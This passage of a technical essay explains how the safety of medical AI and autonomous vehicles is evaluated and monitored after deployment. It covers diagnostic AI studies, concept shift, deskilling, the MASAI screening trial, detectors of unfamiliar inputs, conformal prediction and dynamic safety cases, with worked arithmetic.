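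This design tests diagnosis much better than an exam question that supplies all the facts at once. It supports the claim that, on such cases, MAI-DxO can choose questions and tests and interpret the answers better than a generalist working alone. But the gatekeeper answers every clear question accurately and in clinical language. Many participants in the experiment by Bean and colleagues described their symptoms incompletely, and a simulated patient was a poor substitute for them.

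The choice of cases also limits the claim. None of the journal's patients were healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives. In a clinic where serious disease is rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more wrong diagnoses than correct ones, as with the sepsis alert. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they include only patients the hospital later admitted. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the other records have errors at a similar rate, the researchers marked some correct answers as wrong and some wrong answers as correct.

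The size of the system's advantage also depends on which doctors it is compared with and what they may use. In the earlier version, physicians who could not look anything up scored 20%, while physicians with reference materials scored 36% in the later one. These figures come from separate comparisons, so reference materials may not explain the whole difference. In practice, specialists or teams would usually handle cases this hard. The study did not include them, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*.

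Between April and November 2025, Google tested its own system, AMIE, with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, who described their problem to it in writing before their urgent primary care appointments. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* reports that clinicians did not have to stop any of the 98 conversations for safety reasons, although they noted one invented statement and added clarifications in five. By the 3/n rule, 98 conversations without a safety stop support a claim that fewer than about 3% would need one.

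That claim applies only under the study's conditions. A doctor watched every conversation live, and every patient saw a clinician afterwards. Libnanews' *AMIE* adds that the participants were English-speaking adults who were already patients at the hospital and could use its digital system, and that the study excluded known pregnancies and psychiatric complaints. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's health. Microsoft plans to have patients talk to MAI-DxO directly in a study at the same hospital.

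### When a correct warning prevents the harm

A model can appear from the records to have failed even when staff respond to it exactly as its designers hoped. Suppose a model scores ten patients for their risk of deteriorating in the next day. It gives four a risk of 75%, which triggers a warning, and the other six a risk of about 17%. The model is well calibrated, so if staff did nothing, three of the four and one of the six would deteriorate.

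| | Four patients with a warning | Six patients without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to deteriorate | 3 | 1 |
| Would deteriorate if nobody acted | 3 | 1 |
| Deteriorate after staff act on the warnings | 1 | 1 |

Staff treat all four patients with warnings and prevent two of the three deteriorations, so the model has helped two people. But someone who later compares its predictions with the records finds that three of its four warnings appear false. The model predicted four deteriorations where two occurred, and it missed one of the two. Its AUROC has fallen from 0.79 to 0.56, close to chance.

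Suppose the hospital retrains the model on these records. Among patients like the first four, 25% deteriorated, and among patients like the other six, 17% did, so the new model rates both groups as low risk and no longer issues warnings. Staff stop treating the first group early, and three out of four again deteriorate. Records from that period would show that the original model was right, and retraining on them would restore the warnings.

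The model has caused a concept shift. Patients with the same vital signs now have a lower risk because those signs lead to treatment. This might explain part of the decline that Kopanitsa measured in unchanged hospital models, since treatment would make high-risk patients do better than predicted. It would not explain why low-risk patients did worse than predicted.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this process in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, using about 130,000 intensive care admissions to Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. The researchers assumed that staff acted on some of the predictions and thereby changed some outcomes, then examined three situations:

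- When they retrained a mortality model once on data from a period in which the hospital had used it, its specificity fell by 9 to 39 percentage points.
- When they built a mortality model after the hospital had begun using a kidney injury model, its specificity was 8 to 15 points lower.
- When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

The second result means a hospital can spoil the data for a model it hasn't built yet. The size of the losses depends on how often staff follow a prediction and how well the treatment works, which hospitals seldom know in advance. The simulation shows the problem could be large, but does not measure it in any real hospital.

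Vaid and colleagues found no method of updating models that worked in every situation, and suggested that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. With a record of who received a warning and what staff did next, analysts can try to estimate what would have happened without it. This is difficult if every patient with a high score gets treatment, because analysts then have no similar untreated patients to compare them with. Withholding warnings from a random sample of patients would solve the statistical problem, but it's hard to justify once staff believe that the warnings save lives. A silent test, in which the model runs but staff don't see its scores, avoids the problem only until the scores are shown to staff.

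### Accurate models whose use harms patients

Conversely, a model can harm patients while its test results improve. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyse such cases in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. One of their examples is radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner but may benefit more from radiotherapy.

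Suppose a hospital has always given radiotherapy to every patient. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 30 survive for a year, and of 100 with slow-growing tumours, 60 do. A model trained on these patients correctly predicts one-year survival rates of 30% and 60%. The hospital then stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, to spare those with a poor prognosis the burden of treatment. Without it, only 10 of 100 such patients survive for a year.

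Following the model has caused 20 additional deaths, yet its AUROC has risen from 0.65 to 0.77 because the patients it predicted would die are now more likely to die. A hospital that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model was working better. The mistake was to treat a prediction of survival with radiotherapy as evidence of who would benefit from it. Finding out who would benefit requires comparing similar patients with and without the treatment.

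Checking calibration would reveal a change, because the model predicted 30% survival and only 10% survived. But calibration can't be the standard for success either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, under the assumptions of their analysis, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed outcomes, and so was useless for deciding on treatment. In the earlier example, the warnings that helped two patients also made the model poorly calibrated. The direction of the error gives a clue to whether the model helped or harmed, since those patients did better than predicted and the cancer patients did worse, but a change in the patients or the equipment could produce either pattern.

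These are mathematical results and constructed examples, so they don't show how often real models cause such harm. But they refute a common argument in safety cases, that a model must be safe to use because its predictions are still accurate.

### Changes in clinicians' unaided skill

Developers often argue that care with an AI system is at least as good as care without it. This comparison can go out of date if the system changes how well clinicians work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous. The AI system marks possible growths on the screen.

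Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021 but continued to perform some colonoscopies without it. A study compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One possible explanation is that they had come to rely on the markers and searched less carefully without them.

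The study was observational, however, and other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have found fewer adenomas for that reason alone. The patients may also have differed in ways other than age and sex, which the researchers adjusted for. Critics have doubted that experienced doctors would lose a skill within three months. Over so short a time, a lapse of attention is more plausible than a loss of skill, and it might be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a longer period and then test them all without it.

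If the effect is real, the measured benefit of AI depends on whether the unaided doctors used for comparison were assessed before or after its introduction. Suppose that doctors with AI find adenomas in 30% of patients. That is 1.6 percentage points more than unaided doctors achieved before the introduction and 7.6 points more than they achieved afterwards, but most of the larger gain only makes up for what the doctors had lost. The hospital would also be more dependent on the system, because if the system failed for a day, patients would get worse care than they did before the hospital bought it. A safety case that relies on clinicians to catch the system's errors, or to take over when it stops working, therefore needs evidence about their unaided performance after they have used the system for some time.

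### Averages and individual patients

Doctors who practise patient-centred care choose treatment with patients, considering each person's preferences, other illnesses and circumstances. An average result can be correct for a population but a poor guide for many people in it.

Suppose that using an AI system to guide treatment saves 4 lives per 100 patients who have no other serious illness, but causes 6 extra deaths per 100 frail patients, who tolerate the recommended drugs badly. If 20% of the patients in a trial are frail, the average benefit is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 lives saved per 100. The system saves lives on average in this trial, but using it is the wrong choice for the one patient in five who is frail. At a hospital where 45% of patients are frail, the system would increase deaths overall.

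Researchers can report results separately for frail patients if the trial includes enough of them. But many patients have a combination of illnesses too rare to study in any trial, and their doctors have to judge how far the average result applies to them.

Patients' preferences pose a different problem, which more data about outcomes would not solve. Two patients might have the same 5% risk of dying in an operation that would probably give them two more years of life. One accepts the risk because she wants to see a grandchild grow up, while the other is tired of hospitals and would rather stay at home. Both can be right, so a system that recommends the same choice to both is wrong for one of them, even if it predicts the outcomes perfectly. In the formula for expected harm, L(x, y) therefore depends on what the patient values, which medical records often omit and which can change as an illness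 progresses.

A patient's circumstances also affect whether a recommendation is useful. Daily hospital treatment may be useless to someone who lives two hours away and cares for a disabled partner. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a practical diagnostic system would have to consider discomfort, risk and waiting times as well as cost. Even a reasonable list of possible diagnoses can distress the person who reads it, and a count of correct diagnoses would not include that harm. In the AMIE study, one clinician judged a conversation somewhat harmful because mentioning lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, may have made the patient anxious.

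### The MASAI trial of breast screening

A randomised trial in live care avoids several of these problems because it compares patients' outcomes rather than the accuracy of a model's predictions. In the ten-patient example, a trial would find two deteriorations per ten patients with warnings and four per ten without, and the benefit would be obvious. The result also includes the effects of clinicians who ignore the AI, misunderstand it or rely on it too much.

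The largest such trial in breast screening, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

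The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly meets that standard. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The data are also compatible with an increase of up to 18%, or about three more interval cancers per 10,000 women.

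Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was higher with AI mostly because screening found more cancers. Each group had about 53,000 women, so the interval cancer rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If interval cancers are the ones screening missed, the sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without.

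The AI group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the additional cancers would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have come to light later or not at all. Finding a dangerous cancer years early could save a life, but finding one that would never have caused trouble leads to needless treatment. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many of each kind there were, and women may reasonably differ about whether the chance of early detection is worth the risk of needless treatment. Gommers and colleagues report fewer invasive interval cancers in the AI group (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), which is encouraging, but they present these differences only as descriptive results.

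It's less clear how well the result applies elsewhere. ScreenPoint Medical, which sells AI for mammography, acknowledges in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* that American screening usually has one radiologist per mammogram, takes place every year and often uses three-dimensional images. A clinic with only one reader can't save work by dropping the second, and annual screening leaves less time for an interval cancer to appear. The ratio of 0.88 therefore can't be assumed to hold in the United States, where the benefit could be larger or smaller.

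Any trial that counts interval cancers needs at least two years of follow-up, so the supplier may have replaced the software by the time the results appear. The last women entered MASAI in December 2022, and a clinic that buys a system four years later will probably get a newer version. A new version can be better on average and still miss cancers that the old one found. The clinic could check within months whether the new version detects as many cancers at screening, but would have to wait two years to learn about interval cancers.

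The radiologists may also change. Those in MASAI had learned to read mammograms without AI, but their successors may train with it from the start. In Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Dr. Destounis suggested that Europe might abandon double reading because of staff shortages. Many mammograms would then have only one human reader, and safety would depend on how often that reader notices a cancer the AI has missed. MASAI is good evidence that reading with AI worked for radiologists trained before AI, but a screening service would need new evidence for radiologists who have never worked without it.

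## Detecting in operation that conditions have changed

A trial like MASAI takes years, but a new scanner or a rebuilt junction can change conditions in a day. Operators therefore use run-time monitors to check whether a system is still operating within the conditions its evidence covers. Most monitors measure how unusual the data are, which is only an indirect sign of how safe the system is.

### From observation to response

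A monitor records something about the system or its surroundings, converts it into a score, and triggers a response if the score crosses a threshold. In a car, for example, it might calculate how much each camera picture differs from the test pictures, and slow the car if the difference exceeds a limit that only 1% of the test pictures exceeded.

| Monitor | What it examines | Typical time to a warning | What it can miss |
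|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar-input detector | One picture or patient record | Under a second | Unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones |
| Batch test | Hundreds of inputs or predictions | Days or weeks | Rare cases |
| Data check | Missing, late or impossible values | Seconds to hours | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Outcome check | Predictions and what happened afterwards | Weeks to years | Small changes in risk |

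Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring several of these things at once and over different periods. The lights in a warehouse can fail instantly, but the crops around a farm robot change over weeks.

A car can respond to an alarm by handing control to simpler software. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Simplex" architecture, in which a learned controller normally drives and a monitor can switch to a controller that engineers have verified as safe. The switch has to happen early enough for the second controller to prevent harm. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 40 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time if the alarm is raised 20 metres before a flood.

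Each response has its own risk. A car that stops in a freeway lane endangers the traffic behind it. Handing the decision to a person works only if that person has enough time and information, and people also make mistakes, as the remote worker did in misjudging the school bus in Austin. Suspending a hospital's model keeps patients safe only if staff can still do the work without it. A safety case that relies on a monitor therefore needs evidence about the response as well as the alarm.

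### Detectors of unfamiliar single inputs

Engineers call the detection of unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution detection. One common method uses the features that a neural network calculates from a picture just before it chooses a class. Let z be the list of features for a new picture, μ_c the average features of the training pictures in class c, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary and move together within a class. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

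D²(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The Mahalanobis distance, D, measures how far a picture is from the average relative to the usual variation in each feature. Suppose a network has one class and two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A picture that differs from the average by 2 in only the first feature has D² = (2/1)² = 4. One that differs by 0.5 in only the second has D² = (0.5/0.1)² = 25, so it is much more unusual. If both features follow a normal distribution, 1% of familiar pictures have a D² above about 9.2. A detector with that threshold would accept the first picture and flag the second.

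The method fails when the network's features do not distinguish familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs using the Mahalanobis distance. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

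A better distance formula would solve only part of this problem. In tests with larger networks, using only the most relevant features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the relevant features differed between types of unfamiliar pictures, and an engineer does not know in advance which type will appear. On the harder tests, even a classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures could not fully separate the two.

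Other detectors flag an input when the model gives no class a high probability. But a model can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. A blurred picture of a cat can be hard to classify even if the training set contained many like it, while a model trained only on cats and dogs may give "dog" a high probability when shown an airplane. A separate detector with its own features can catch some unfamiliar inputs that the driving model misses, but it needs more computing and can miss others.

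### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 1% of familiar ones. Of a million inputs, 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 familiar inputs. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are correct.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs. The table shows this trade-off, assuming the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow normal distributions with the same spread.

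| Familiar inputs flagged | Unfamiliar inputs flagged | Correct alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 60% | 60 | 100 | 37% |

The best alarm threshold depends on the response to an alarm. If a hospital responds only by having a doctor read the flagged scans, a 1% false-alarm rate adds five readings for every 500 scans, which may be acceptable. At the same rate, a car that scores one picture per second would have 36 false alarms an hour, so it could not stop for each one.

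Engineers could require three alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of three consecutive false alarms would be one in a million, and the detector would still flag 86% of unfamiliar objects that stayed in view for three pictures. But consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next two.

### Statistical tests on batches

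A batch test compares a group of recent inputs with a reference group from the validation study. It can detect a change too small to notice in any single input, such as a slight increase in the brightness of every scan.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, use a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A neural network called an encoder first summarises each image as a list of numbers, z. The similarity of two images is κ(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ), which is 1 for identical summaries and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. Then

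MMD² = A + B − 2C,

where A is the average similarity between two reference images, B is the average between two new images, and C is the average between a reference image and a new one. If A and B are both 0.60 and C is 0.55, MMD² is 0.10. To find out whether chance could explain this, the software mixes all the images, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD². It repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give 0.10 or more, the difference is statistically significant at the usual level.

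A simpler test compares the distribution of the model's predictions in the two groups. Roschewitz and colleagues found that this test and MMD detect different changes. With 250 mammography exams, the test on predictions detected only 25% of changes in the mix of scanners, while MMD detected at least 80% with any trained encoder. For changes in prevalence, the test on predictions did much better. With 1,000 images, a combination of the two tests detected more than 80% of shifts of nearly every type.

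Detection also depends on the choice of encoder. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, an earlier simulation with retinal images, found MMD less accurate at detecting shifts than tests on the model's predictions. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best results from encoders trained without diagnostic labels. A diagnostic model's own features are less suitable because training does little to make them capture differences that do not affect the diagnosis.

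A hospital that ran a batch test every day with a 5% false-alarm rate would get about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing had changed. A batch can also miss rare cases. If one patient in 10,000 has an unfamiliar condition, a batch of 500 has only a 5% chance of including one. If the hospital keeps replacing the reference group with last month's patients, a slow change may never trigger an alarm, because each month looks like the one before.

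### Telling a new scanner from a change in prevalence

The right correction depends on the type of shift, but a new scanner and a rise in disease can both increase a model's average score. Roschewitz and colleagues distinguish them without new diagnoses:

1. Test the predictions and the image features for any difference from the reference group.
2. If there is one, estimate the new prevalence from the model's predictions.
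3. Resample the reference images so that they have this prevalence.
4. Compare the features again. If the difference has disappeared, attribute it to prevalence. If it remains, the images themselves have changed.
5. If the images have changed, compare the predictions again. If they differed before the resampling but no longer do, prevalence has changed as well.

With 500 images, the method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts. It identified 89% of covariate shifts caused by different scanners or image sources, using 500 images or 250 mammography exams. With 1,000 images, it correctly identified 85% of mixtures of the two types. The researchers created these shifts by resampling existing datasets, so each one belonged to a category that the method recognises. Real changes may fall outside these categories, which do not include concept shift.

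Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for prevalence when the cause is a covariate shift may drastically worsen calibration, although they did not measure the effect. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a new scanner causes the software to give a score of 18% to a patient whose true risk is 10%. If the software then corrects for an apparent doubling of prevalence to 20%, it multiplies the patient's odds by 0.25/0.111 = 2.25, which raises the score to 33%, more than three times the true risk.

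The opposite mistake can hide real disease. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) corrects for a new scanner by adjusting the model's scores until their distribution matches the one from the old scanner. This worked well when the scanner was the only important change. On one mammography scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 rose from 0.295 to 0.651 without using any new diagnoses. On two others, this measure hardly changed, but the correction restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity.

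The method assumes that prevalence has stayed roughly the same. Suppose a sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and prevalence rises from 10% to 20%. The alert should now flag 240 of every 1,000 patients instead of 170. Forcing the scores back to their old distribution would reduce the number to 170 even though twice as many patients had sepsis. The researchers therefore advise against applying the correction automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown, and suggest waiting a few days so that people can investigate.

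### Checks on data and outcomes

Simple rules can detect many faults without a statistical model of the inputs. A hospital can set a range for each laboratory value, a maximum age for each result and a limit on the share of missing inputs. The number for lactate, a blood test used in sepsis, is about nine times larger in milligrams per decilitre than in millimoles per litre. A mildly raised result of 18 milligrams per decilitre would look life-threatening if the model processed it as 18 millimoles per litre. A unit check would catch this error, but a range check might not, because a very sick patient can have a lactate of 18 millimoles per litre.

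Delay can make a correct value misleading. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels almost 9 metres in 0.3 seconds, so a position that was accurate when the camera recorded it is wrong by the time the planner uses it. Zheng and colleagues recommend that when data are missing, late or inconsistent, a component should report "unknown" or a degraded status instead of passing on a normal-looking value. Kopanitsa found that missing and late data increased in hospitals before calibration worsened, which suggests that such checks can also warn early that predictions are becoming less accurate.

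Outcome checks, which compare predictions with what later happened, are the most direct test of a model's accuracy, but they take time. Suppose a model predicts 20 sepsis cases a month at a hospital. If the true average is 30, the expected excess in one month is more than twice the normal random variation of about 4.5 cases, so staff might notice it quickly. If the true average is 22, the total expected excess takes 20 months to reach twice the random variation over the same period. Outcome checks can also make a correct warning look false when staff act on it and prevent the predicted harm.

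### Changes in inputs and changes in risk

The size of a change in a system's inputs does not determine how dangerous the change is. If a city replaces its orange street lights with white ones, every night-time picture changes, but a car may detect pedestrians just as well or better. If road crews start to mark closed lanes with fewer cones, most pictures stay the same, but the car may drive into a closure. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy at recognising unfamiliar inputs as a measure of safety, because a system can handle an unfamiliar situation safely.

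A concept shift may not change the inputs. Suppose a new strain of bacteria resists the usual antibiotics, but patients arrive with the same symptoms and test results as before. More of them die, but a monitor that uses only the inputs and the model's predictions will raise alarms as often as it did before. More data of the same kind or a better algorithm would not help, because those inputs and predictions contain no information about the change.

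*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination. The model would greatly overestimate the risk of death if it were used after vaccination became widespread. If its inputs did not include vaccination status, two patients with identical inputs could have very different risks. Hospital staff would know about the vaccines, so a good monitoring plan should include a way for them to report changes in treatment.

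A hospital that detects a concept shift (a change in how patient data relate to outcomes) may have to retrain or withdraw its model. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), adjusting the predicted risks can help when the model still ranks patients reliably, but it cannot fix a concept shift.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested label-free monitoring on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital within two weeks and updated the estimate every 24 hours. The monitor applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the model's predictions, so it did not require data on which patients had died. The researchers moved a 14-day window through the records one day at a time to find when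 shifts occurred.

| Change | Did the monitor detect a shift? |
|---|---|
| Patients from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals | Yes |
| Younger patients | Yes, and more strongly at younger ages |
| Male or female patients | No |
| Model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| Model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
| Number of BNP tests (for heart failure) or D-dimer tests (for blood clots) | Yes |
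| Upgrade to a more sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) | No |
| COVID-19 pandemic | Only in April 2020, not over the period as a whole |

Some of the detected shifts mattered for patients. After the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. The lack of an alarm is harder to interpret. The model performed about equally well for men and women, so a change in their proportions may have been harmless. The troponin upgrade may also have had little effect on the predictions, but Roschewitz and colleagues' results show that tests on predictions can miss changes in the inputs. The choice of window also matters, since a comparison over the whole period concealed a shift during the first wave of COVID-19.

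Subasri and colleagues then simulated retraining the model whenever the monitor detected a shift. The best version tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time and retrained on the previous 60 days of data. During the pandemic, its AUROC was 0.44 higher than that of an unchanged model (standard deviation 0.02, p = 0.007).

Updating the model plausibly helped, but an AUROC gain of 0.44 is hard to believe. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have averaged at most 0.56, close to chance. Yet for the main groups of diseases, the original model had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.87 on test data from 2019 and 2020. The researchers also chose the retraining settings by comparing results within the simulation, which probably favoured the updated model.

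Detecting the shift did not require data on patient outcomes, but retraining did, because the new model had to be trained on records of which recent patients had died. Training for too long also made the model lose older patterns. An alarm might therefore be more useful as a reason to investigate than as a trigger for retraining.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

A model can also report how uncertain it is about each case, and refer the uncertain ones to a person. Conformal prediction does this by replacing a single answer with a set of possible answers that includes the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a sepsis model, it works as follows:

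1. Take 99 past patients whose outcomes are known and who were not in the training data.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true outcome, so that a surprising outcome has a high score.
3. Sort the scores and use the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n patients and an allowed error rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
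4. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 30%. A patient with a 20% risk of sepsis gets the set "no sepsis", and one with an 80% risk gets "sepsis". A patient with a 40% risk gets both, so the software refers that patient to a doctor.

The guarantee assumes that the new patient and the past patients are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though more sets will then contain both outcomes. But if conditions change between the past patients and the new one, the guarantee no longer applies.

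Even when it applies, the guarantee is an average over all patients and can hide errors in the group that matters most. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, tested a model on records of 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. The simulated system released patients without review if their prediction set contained only "survives". After a correction for prevalence, the share of patients sent for review fell from 100% to 42.5%, while the sets still included the true outcome 91% of the time. But on average, the system released 39% of the patients who died.

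This is possible because most patients survive, so the average mainly reflects survivors. If 22.8% of patients die and the sets may be wrong for 10% of all patients, they could be wrong for up to 0.10/0.228 = 44% of those who die. Setting a separate threshold for each outcome reduced the releases among patients who died to 1.7%, but sent 95.6% of all patients for review. Setting a threshold with a 90% guarantee for deaths requires at least nine deaths, but the samples of 31 patients used for this contained about seven on average. The study is small and retrospective, so the exact rates may differ elsewhere, but the arithmetic applies to any rare outcome.

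### Conformal prediction when conditions change

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) relaxes the assumption of exchangeability by weighting each past case in proportion to Q(x)/P(x), as in the reweighting of rainy miles. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same approach for prevalence shift, with weights based on the frequencies of outcomes instead of inputs. The 90% guarantee holds again if the weights are correct and nothing else has changed.

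*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that weighting makes the result less stable because it reduces the effective number of cases. A common estimate of that number is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each case's weight. With the weights from the rain example, 7.5 for rainy cases and 0.87 for dry ones, 1,000 past cases that include 20 rainy ones have an effective number of only about 540.

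When nobody knows how conditions have changed, engineers can choose fixed weights instead, for example by weighting recent cases more heavily than old ones. *JAWS* (2022) describes this extension by Barber and colleagues. It does not require exchangeability, but the guaranteed rate falls below 90% by an amount that depends on how much the old and new cases differ. Since that difference is unknown, an operator usually can't say what rate is still guaranteed.

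*WATCH* (2025) uses weighted conformal prediction as a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when new cases no longer fit, even after weighting. A second monitor checks only the inputs. The likely cause is an extreme covariate shift if both raise an alarm, and a concept shift if only the first does. Making that distinction requires the true outcomes, so a hospital would still have to wait for its patients' diagnoses.

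## Safety cases that are revised after release

A monitor's alarm shows that conditions have changed, but the operator still has to work out which safety claims are now in doubt. This is much easier if the safety case records for each claim the evidence, the assumptions linking the evidence to the claim, an indicator of whether those assumptions still hold, and a threshold at which someone has to act. Engineers call a case that the operator keeps updating in this way a dynamic safety case. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, trace the idea to a 2015 paper by Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli.

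### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to tie measurements called safety performance indicators (SPIs) to safety claims. For example, the number of times a car fails to yield to a pedestrian is an SPI if the safety case includes a claim that such failures are rarer than a stated limit. The average wait for a robotaxi is not an SPI, because no safety claim depends on it.

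UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, such as crashes, from leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which can give a warning before anyone is hurt. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), a safety case that relies on lagging indicators alone does not meet the standard. But using a leading indicator assumes that it rises and falls with the risk. If engineers make a car less sensitive to obstacles, for example, it will make fewer emergency stops, so an indicator that counts those stops would improve while the car became more dangerous.

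UL 4600 lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard defines "safe" by reference to the safety case, so the people who write the case also decide what the word means. The standard strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards instead of judging each one alone. Fifty hazards that each cause 0.01 serious crashes per million miles might all look negligible, but together they cause 0.5, more than twice the rate of 0.21 for human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates.

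### From a breached threshold to new evidence

The table sets out one claim about a robotaxi and one about a sepsis alert, with invented numbers.

| | Robotaxi on freeways | Sepsis alert on the wards |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the closed lanes it approaches | The alert flags at least 75% of sepsis patients before a doctor diagnoses them |
| Evidence | 3,000 test approaches to closed lanes without an entry | A study of last year's patients, in which the alert flagged 80% in time |
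| Assumption | Road crews mark closures as they did in the tests | Laboratory results reach the model as quickly as they did in the study |
| Indicator | Closures that the car recognises late or not at all | Risk scores calculated without a recent lactate result |
| Usual value | 2% | 10% |
| Threshold | 20 in a batch of 500 closures (4%) | 15% in any week |

The robotaxi's operator compares the cars' logs with the road authority's list of closures, so that closures the cars never recognised also count. If nothing has changed, a batch of 500 closures has about a 0.3% chance of reaching the threshold. Suppose a batch contains 31 late or missed recognitions. The operator suspends freeway driving, investigates, and finds that 24 of the 31 happened where a contractor had replaced cones with thin posts. The assumption about road markings is false at those closures. The tests included no thin posts,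 so they provide no evidence about those closures.

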